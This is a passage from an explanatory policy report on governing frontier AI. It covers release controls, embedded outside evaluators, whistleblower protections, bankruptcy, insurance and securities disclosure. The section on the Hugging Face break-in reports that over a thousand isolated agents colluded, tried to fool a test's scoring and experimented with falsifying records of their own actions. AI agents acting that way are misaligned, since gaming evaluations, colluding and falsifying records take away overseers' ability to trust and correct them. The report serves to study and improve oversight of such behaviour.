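The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires much stronger evidence for medicines. The maker must show that a drug is safe and effective, normally with controlled trials in patients. If the evidence is inadequate, the FDA must refuse approval, even if nobody has shown that the drug is dangerous. The maker can then ask for a hearing and appeal to a federal court.

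| | What the maker supplies | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI service in China | Its own security assessment, blocked keywords and test questions | The provider shows that the service meets the standard |
| New medicine in the US | Laboratory results, clinical trials and manufacturing details | The maker shows that the drug is safe and effective |
| Fable 5 in June 2026 | A new safeguard and promises of cooperation | The government published no proof of danger; Anthropic had to satisfy officials to get the controls lifted |

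It is harder for an AI developer to prove that a model is safe than for a drug company to prove that a drug is. A drug trial tests one use in one type of patient, and the pill stays the same afterwards. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and someone may find a new jailbreak the week after approval. A government could more realistically require the developer to show that it ran specified tests, that its safeguards withstood skilled attackers for a set time, and that it can withdraw the model quickly.

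### Approving software that changes every week

If a developer updates a model weekly and each update needs a 30-day review, four newer versions will be waiting by the time the first one is approved. Since 2022, US law has partly addressed this problem for medical devices by letting the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and doesn't need new approval if it keeps to the plan.

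An AI developer could similarly get approval for a model and a range of updates. A change that made the model more polite could go out immediately, while one that pushed its hacking score past a set limit would need a new review. However, small changes can also do harm. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025 would have passed any test of hacking ability. Monitoring after release and a quick way to restore the old version are more useful for such faults than a longer review beforehand.

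Drug regulation also covers research. A company must tell the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and can start 30 days later unless the agency objects. A similar rule for tests of models with dangerous hacking skills could have required OpenAI to show an official how it would contain its agents before the Hugging Face break-in. The deadline would also stop an overworked agency from blocking research by not replying.

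### Delay, favouritism and the advantage of size

Suppose a 30-day review costs a developer and its customers $100 million, and the worst accident the model could cause would do $50 billion of damage. The review is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of that accident by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the worst plausible accident would do only $10 million of damage, the review would cost more than the damage it could prevent. This is a good reason to limit government control of releases to severe dangers and leave most other harms to courts and ordinary regulation.

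Delay can also make people less safe. While Fable was offline, several cybersecurity leaders urged the government to reverse its decision, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. Defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws, while attackers could still use other models.

Political favouritism is a bigger worry because officials can hide it behind security concerns. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of Claude, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the withdrawal was an attempt to punish the company. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, since it suggests that officials were worried about powerful hacking models in general. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a legal order after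 it had launched. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether this difference was due to the models or to the companies' relations with the White House.

Incompetence could produce the same pattern. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the approval process as "almost vibes-based" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed, PYMNTS reported.

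Large companies have an advantage in any such system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly saw a draft of the framework and jointly suggested changes, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Anthropic has also promised the government technical staff and significant computing power for testing. A start-up could hardly match that, and one that wasn't invited to the meetings doesn't know what it would have to do. Exempting less capable models would spare most small companies. For the few that build a frontier model, the government could pay for the tests and publish the procedure.

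Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to write the power to stop a release into law. The center would make it temporary, require disclosure and court review, and perhaps add a congressional veto. Anthropic's draft bill requires proof of imminent catastrophe, which may come too late for a model that thousands of hackers could start using within hours. Congress could instead let officials stop a release immediately for 14 days, and require them to persuade a judge to extend the stop. The judge could review classified evidence in private. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its order against Anthropic in court by June 26, or let Fable return.

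## Outside evaluators and employees who report problems

Regulators and attorneys general need evidence about a model, as does a judge deciding whether the government may hold it back. California struggled to get such evidence from OpenAI even with subpoenas. Outsiders without subpoena power mostly learn about a developer's safety problems when the company gives evaluators access or an employee reports them.

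### From testing a model to working inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes a summary of such a test on GPT-5.6 Sol. The summary came out about two weeks before copies of Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on how a company monitors its models, and an evaluator who can only send questions to a model learns nothing about that monitoring.

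An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with employee-like access to its staff and systems. Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

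A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, the nonprofit Transluce examines how models behave, and Goodfire analyses models' inner workings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. The details below come mostly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the other agreements.

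| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up its research | Employee-like, for six people | Its conclusions, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Its findings, after redactions and possible delay |
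| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports; OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Results about released models only |
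| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers analyse model internals | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of that pledge, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. A narrow scope can be useful because an evaluator with one clear question is more likely to answer it in six weeks. But a narrow scope also lets the company decide which questions outsiders ask. Transluce can request more access during its work, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

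The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week and the logs from that week are missing. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how the refusal limits its conclusions.

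### After a bad finding

None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a release. The strongest provision is in Transluce's agreement, under which the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee can halt a release, so a bad finding will at least reach people who can act on it. But they don't have to act, and the public may never learn what they read, particularly if the finding concerns a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

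Anthropic relies more on publicity. METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly met its threshold for automated AI research, and five days later Anthropic disclosed that it had. The timing suggests METR had some influence, but Anthropic cited its own expectations, so METR's review may have made no difference.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR has no such backing, and in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the writer SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has some protection because ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic. That protection is weakest when Anthropic has the most to hide, because a damaging report could then harm the company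 more than the embarrassment would.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days over three visits in July and August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains in unusual detail what they could and could not see.

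On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. The company had found these by searching for signs of intrusion, so the sample could have missed agents that helped in other ways. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and later supplied the results of a broader search. Without this further access, they would have had less than a quarter of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they ended up with. To check coverage, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that they had the transcripts of the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

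With this access, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. OpenAI had said the agents were seeking the test answers. More than a thousand agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to cooperate, and some had experimented on a small scale with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to sell, so a test tied to a public release would not have covered that model.

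OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, including which models took part and how they reasoned. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Wijk and colleagues also could not examine the agents' similar conduct in training since May, or the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. These limits matter for California's lawsuit, which depends partly on warnings that OpenAI allegedly missed in May and June. The report is good evidence about the agents' conduct in July, but it can't show whether the company should have foreseen it.

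The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and let them paraphrase others. They said that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the public version is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own post-mortem is 37.

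### More evidence than people can read

The three investigators had six days to review the 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and about 65 working years to read them all.

They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no case of Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Using a different developer's model would have made the analysis more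 independent, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. A team working at that rate all year would need about $24 million in credits. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so credits for one such team would take about a third of that money. Evaluators therefore still depend on developers for computing power even when they accept no fee.

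Skilled evaluators are also scarce, and the few there are can't do this work and watch every training run. METR reviews several companies, and in 2026 its staff also tested the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. Each test took three weeks and found new weaknesses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models over the same four weeks.

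Anthropic has tried to add capacity for outside evaluation by hiring Accenture, a large consulting firm, to attack its new models and test its safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would be far more money than METR has, but Accenture is the largest business user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so it would be judging a company that pays it and whose product it relies on.

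### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can happen when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The state required polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each factory hired its own auditor and could switch the next year. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

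The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system, and for the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers visited some factories without warning and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, such as soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between factories, and the dirtiest factories cut it most. Some auditors worked under both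 systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the problem was their incentives rather than their skill or character.

AI evaluation has only one of these features, and only in part. METR and Transluce take no payment from the developers they assess, and METR is funded by donations. But there is no common pool of funding, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it concedes that pooled or government money would be better. Developers choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who work on its premises. Nobody routinely repeats an evaluator's work. METR and Apollo will both study OpenAI, but they are answering different questions.

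An evaluator that refuses a fee still isn't fully independent, because it needs the company to give it access again. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls as they drafted and edited their report, though they stand by their conclusions. Gyges writes that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with some of them, which would probably disqualify an accountant. METR discloses these ties. Its public disagreement with Anthropic over the research threshold is some evidence of independence, though the question was a close call.

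A government could copy much of the Gujarat system by charging every large developer a levy, paying evaluators from it and drawing their names from an approved list. The repeat checks would be harder to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions twice and compare the numbers, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A second team could still check the same transcripts for omissions and errors. The trial changed several features at once, so it can't show whether changing who paid the auditors would have done much good on its own.

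### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

Employees know things that evaluators might never think to ask about, but revealing them can end their careers. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and some had only a week to decide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, even though he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

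Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares, some of them signed by Altman. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. It kept the promise in force where it had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

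Publicity worked quickly, without a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation. But it worked only because someone was willing to risk a fortune, and nobody knows how many warnings the agreements had already prevented. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to drop such agreements and let staff raise concerns openly. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

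### Legal protection for employees

SB 53 partly addresses that complaint. Since January 2026, a frontier developer in California may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also may not punish them for reporting violations of SB 53. The company may not use a contract to prevent these reports, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not block them.

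SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover a salesperson who overhears that the company is hiding a dangerous test result, or a contractor who red-teams the model. A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, as the employees behind the November reports about unreleased models did.

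An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If they were dismissed, for example, and show that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from reporting problems. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

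Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company, give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation, and tell directors about reports at least every quarter. Telling directors makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody warned them. The company may still be able to work out who made an anonymous report if only a few people knew about the test it describes.

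An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. The salesperson could use it if hiding the test result was illegal. It would be less useful to an engineer who thinks a chatbot is harming lonely teenagers but can't identify a rule that was broken. SB 53 wouldn't help that engineer either, because harm to individual users doesn't meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

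The table compares California's rules with the EU's and with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties.

| | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
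| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with serious dangers |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities and some colleagues | The employer, public authorities and sometimes the public | Federal authorities, Congress and the employer |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Remedies under national law, including compensation | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

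The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel, but would have trouble enforcing a European country's employment protections against an American employer.

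Grassley's bill would cover engineers anywhere in the US, and companies couldn't use employment contracts to make them waive the bill's protections or force them into arbitration. Employees would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department took too long. The bill had not become law when California's SB 53 took effect, so AI engineers in other states had to rely on their own state's laws or on narrower federal ones, such as those protecting people who report securities fraud.

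### When secrecy is justified

Evaluators and employees can both reveal information that would help criminals. When METR finds a way past a company's monitoring, publishing the method immediately would show attackers how to use it, and the text could end up in the training data of later models. Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that let them use public models at its expense, and in May METR saw attackers probing its systems. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but called both incidents near misses.

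METR divides information into six levels of confidentiality to limit the damage from a leak. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use code names in conversation, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Every additional evaluator with deep access gives thieves another target, which is a fair argument for having fewer evaluators with better security.

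Companies also hide information for commercial reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who can't see it have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

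Anthropic's reason has some merit, since details of a faster way to train models could intensify the race that pushes companies to cut safety work. But those details are worth a lot of money, and Anthropic decides what to remove. Cotra argues that the evidence itself should be public where possible, because researchers can't develop safety standards from judgments whose basis they can't see. Her argument is strongest for evidence about how a model behaved and how the company responded, which rivals can rarely use to build a better product. It is weaker for training methods and how much computing power a company uses.

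Much of the conflict is over when to publish findings. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and evaluators could treat weaknesses in monitoring the same way. For material that must stay secret longer, a regulator or a court-appointed expert could read the full report and decide whether each redaction is justified.

Employees already have a limited version of this arrangement. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law from 2016, gives people immunity from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. An OpenAI engineer could give California's attorney general an unredacted log that the company had withheld, if the engineer suspected that it showed a crime or a broken safety rule. The immunity would not cover posting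 the same log online.

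## Whether the company can pay: insurance, insolvency and investors

Someone who wins a lawsuit against an AI developer can collect only what the company's assets and insurance will cover. If these are too small to cover the harm the company may cause, the company is judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that being judgment-proof also affects how a company behaves before anyone is hurt.

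### A tenth of the damage

Suppose a developer has $100 million in assets and no insurance, and its model causes $1 billion of harm. The victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses. Even if a court added $5 billion in punitive damages, the company could pay no more than $100 million. Its shareholders would lose their investment but would not have to make up the difference.

Suppose a safeguard costing $5 million a year would cut the annual chance of this accident from 2% to 1%. It would reduce the expected harm by $10 million, so it is worth the money to society. Under strict liability, though, it would reduce the company's expected bill by only $1 million, so a company that cares only about money won't buy it.

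Negligence gives the company a stronger incentive, because buying the safeguard removes its whole expected bill if courts treat the purchase as reasonable care.

| Company's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it buy the $5 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $2 million | No |
| $300 million | $3 million | $6 million | Only under negligence |
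| $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |

The middle row is a point in favour of negligence for medium-sized companies, provided that courts can work out which safeguards were reasonable.

A company with few assets also has little reason to buy insurance. If the accident has a 2% chance of happening each year, a policy for the full $1 billion would have to cost about $20 million a year just to cover the insurer's expected payout. Without the policy, the smallest company in the table has an expected loss of only $2 million a year.

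The largest developers could pay $1 billion. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. A company of that size would struggle to pay only after a much larger disaster. Its stock market value is a poor guide to what it could pay, because a disaster that produced huge claims would also lower its share price. Smaller companies can run out of money paying for much more ordinary harm.

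### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, the company Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing power in the first eight months of the year and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August.

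Character.ai blamed its bankruptcy on legal and regulatory costs as well as the expense of running its models. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filings, the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. The case is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits can ruin an AI company, and better evidence that a company facing injury claims can run out of money for other reasons.

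At an auction in December, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a licence to some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims belonging to Character.AI, for $20 million. Character.AI announced both results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales would raise about $45 million in cash, which is less than Character.AI's debts even before it pays for the bankruptcy. A judge was due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8.

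Nobody outside the case can easily tell how the families fared. The January settlement covered injuries to minors, including two suicides, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Its terms are confidential, and the early bankruptcy filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't address the lawsuits. If Character.AI paid its share by the summer, the families can probably keep it, although a bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made in the 90 days before filing. Any family still waiting for money from the company would normally be an unsecured creditor. Unsecured creditors, including suppliers, share whatever is left after secured lenders and the bankruptcy lawyers are paid.

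People who haven't yet sued could be worse off. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts private suits against the company. Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before the auction raised the price, required a court finding that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale. With such a finding, a parent who discovered in 2027 what a chatbot had told their child in 2025 might have no claim against the company running the same chatbot.

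Without this protection, buyers would pay less, leaving less for existing creditors, including injured people. But it harms victims who don't yet know they have a claim, and courts have sometimes refused to enforce it against them. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some car owners sue General Motors' successor despite a similar order, because the old company had known about a faulty ignition switch and had not given them proper notice before the sale.

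### What the states and Google can still do

Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from suing to enforce its consumer or safety laws, but the state can't collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy process. Kentucky had already sued Character.AI in January. Other states had investigated the company and tried to negotiate safety terms, but the talks failed before it filed for bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

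With little money to collect, the states tried to influence the sale. On October 14 they told the court what they would want from any buyer, including age checks that don't rely on the birthdate a user types in and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the planned sale of user data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind Smirks and Pangs (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

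Character.AI said in December that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18, but the states believe the company misclassified many children as adults. Character.AI had also stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as minors, and the states pointed out that a buyer could reverse this. The judge could make such protections a condition of the sale, but the November contract required that the court's order impose no obligations the buyer had not accepted. Insisting on strict terms might therefore lose the buyer and much of the money for creditors.

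Google can still pay. Harrison Dupré recounts that in 2024, weeks before Garcia sued, Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI and rehired its founders. Press reports at the time said the deal bought out Character.AI's investors, so those investors made money from a company that later couldn't pay its debts.

Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't normally protect other defendants. A new claimant could argue that Google supplied a defective component, the theory that Judge Conway allowed Garcia to pursue. Garcia's case settled, so no court has decided whether Google was liable. Kentucky's complaint names Character.AI and its two founders, but not Google.

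### When an insurer can make a company safer

Liability insurance pays claims that a company might be unable to pay itself. It can also prevent accidents, because an insurer can charge careful customers less, require precautions and send inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, became known for inspecting the boilers it insured, at a time when boilers often exploded.

Suppose the law required the developer with $100 million in assets to insure itself for the full $1 billion. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be $20 million without the safeguard and $10 million with it. The developer would now buy the $5 million safeguard because it would save $10 million on its premium.

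This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place and effective. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer saves $5 million by omitting the safeguard. The developer would then have even less reason to be careful than without insurance, because it would no longer risk its own $100 million. Shavell recognised this danger in 1986.

Boiler insurers could inspect the equipment and learn from a long record of explosions. An AI insurer has few past claims to learn from, and a model may change before the policy expires. Insurers also don't always try to prevent losses. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the market for insuring company directors against shareholder suits, and reported that insurers did little to monitor how their clients were run.

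*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance is most likely to improve safety where other pressures are weak. It considers insurance a good fit for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers put little pressure on a company to prevent them. But it concludes that insurance would make frontier AI safer only with government intervention, such as requiring developers to insure with a specialised insurer or one they own together.

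### Insurers back away from AI

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, also introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. One excludes both bodily injury and property damage.

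These exclusions mostly affect deployers, such as a clinic that uses an AI assistant. If a patient sues and the clinic's policy excludes AI, the clinic has to pay from its own funds, and the developer's contract may cap what the clinic can recover. The clinic may respond by demanding better terms or using AI less, but it may not notice the exclusion until someone sues.

Insurers have good reason to be wary. An insurer with 10,000 clients can usually count on most of them making few or no claims in a given year. But if all 10,000 use the same model and an update costs each of them $1 million, the insurer faces $10 billion in claims in the same week.

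The large developers appear to have little insurance for their size. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. A company that does this pays for its own mistakes, which gives it a reason to be careful. But no outsider inspects its safeguards or adds to the money victims can collect.

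Some newer insurers do test AI products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and outside audits. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before insuring it against performing worse than expected. This insurance suits a business whose AI customer service agent might invent a refund policy, but it is far too small to cover a catastrophe. It also mostly covers companies that sell or use AI applications, not the developers of frontier models.

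### Compulsory cover and the nuclear precedent

Drivers in most US states must have insurance because many couldn't otherwise pay for a serious crash. Legislators could similarly require any company that offers a chatbot to the public to carry, say, $50 million of cover for injuries. Injured users could then claim on the policy even if the company went bankrupt, and its other creditors generally could not claim on it. The law would have to forbid AI exclusions in these policies, because a policy with one would not cover injuries caused by the chatbot.

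Nuclear power offers a model for larger accidents. Private insurers would not provide enough cover for the first American reactors, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions provide roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised only to consider further action if damages exceed it.

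Each nuclear operator may have to pay for another's accident, so it has a financial reason to care about safety at other plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up their own organisation to inspect one another's plants.

An AI version might require six large developers to contribute up to $20 billion each after a catastrophe caused by any of them, creating a fund of up to $120 billion. A developer could then lose $20 billion because a rival cut its safety tests, so it would have a reason to object instead of weakening its own safeguards to keep up. But rivals would need to see one another's safety evidence, which raises trade-secret and competition-law problems. A fund with six members is also much more fragile than one that draws on more than 90 reactors, particularly if the disaster makes customers abandon AI.

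Even the American nuclear fund could be too small. Japan's government has estimated the total cost of the Fukushima disaster, including clean-up, at more than 20 trillion yen, several times what the fund could pay. Critics regard the limit on liability as a subsidy because operators pay nothing for the risk of damage above it. A similar limit for AI could encourage developers to take the risks that worry people most.

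Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure these risks and charge developers in advance. Experts, including the developers, would estimate each company's risk, and the fees could pay for safety research. This avoids the judgment-proof problem because the company pays while it still has money. But the fees, like the punitive damages Gabriel Weil proposed, would depend on the estimated chance of something that has never happened. Political pressure could also keep the fees low, and the public would bear the loss.

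Compulsory insurance could also favour large developers, since a start-up would have to pay the premium before it had much revenue. That disadvantage is acceptable for ordinary injuries, because a company that can't afford to insure against injuring its users is leaving them to bear the cost. But insurers can't yet measure the risk of catastrophes well enough for compulsory insurance to replace direct safety rules.

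### What a share offering makes a company disclose

Investors can lose their whole investment in a company, so they have some reason to ask about its safety. Securities law requires a company to make written disclosures when it sells shares to the public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, which contains the prospectus, to the Securities and Exchange Commission on June 1, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to the investor guide *Anthropic IPO*, the final prospectus is dated November 18, the day before trading began.

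A prospectus must describe the main risks of buying the shares. For an AI developer, these can include a dangerous model, large injury claims, a government order to withdraw a product, or a decision to put the company's mission ahead of profit. A warning about the mission also helps directors who later delay a release for safety reasons, because shareholders can hardly claim they weren't warned.

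If a registration statement is false or leaves out something important, people who bought shares in the offering can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too unless they investigated properly, which gives them a reason to question the company's claims about safety.

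A company can also mislead investors by describing a problem as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

This may explain why Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold comes from a safety framework that the company can rewrite. But once Anthropic had concluded that it met the threshold, securities law gave it a strong reason to say so before selling shares, because omitting it would have been legally risky.

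### Whose losses count

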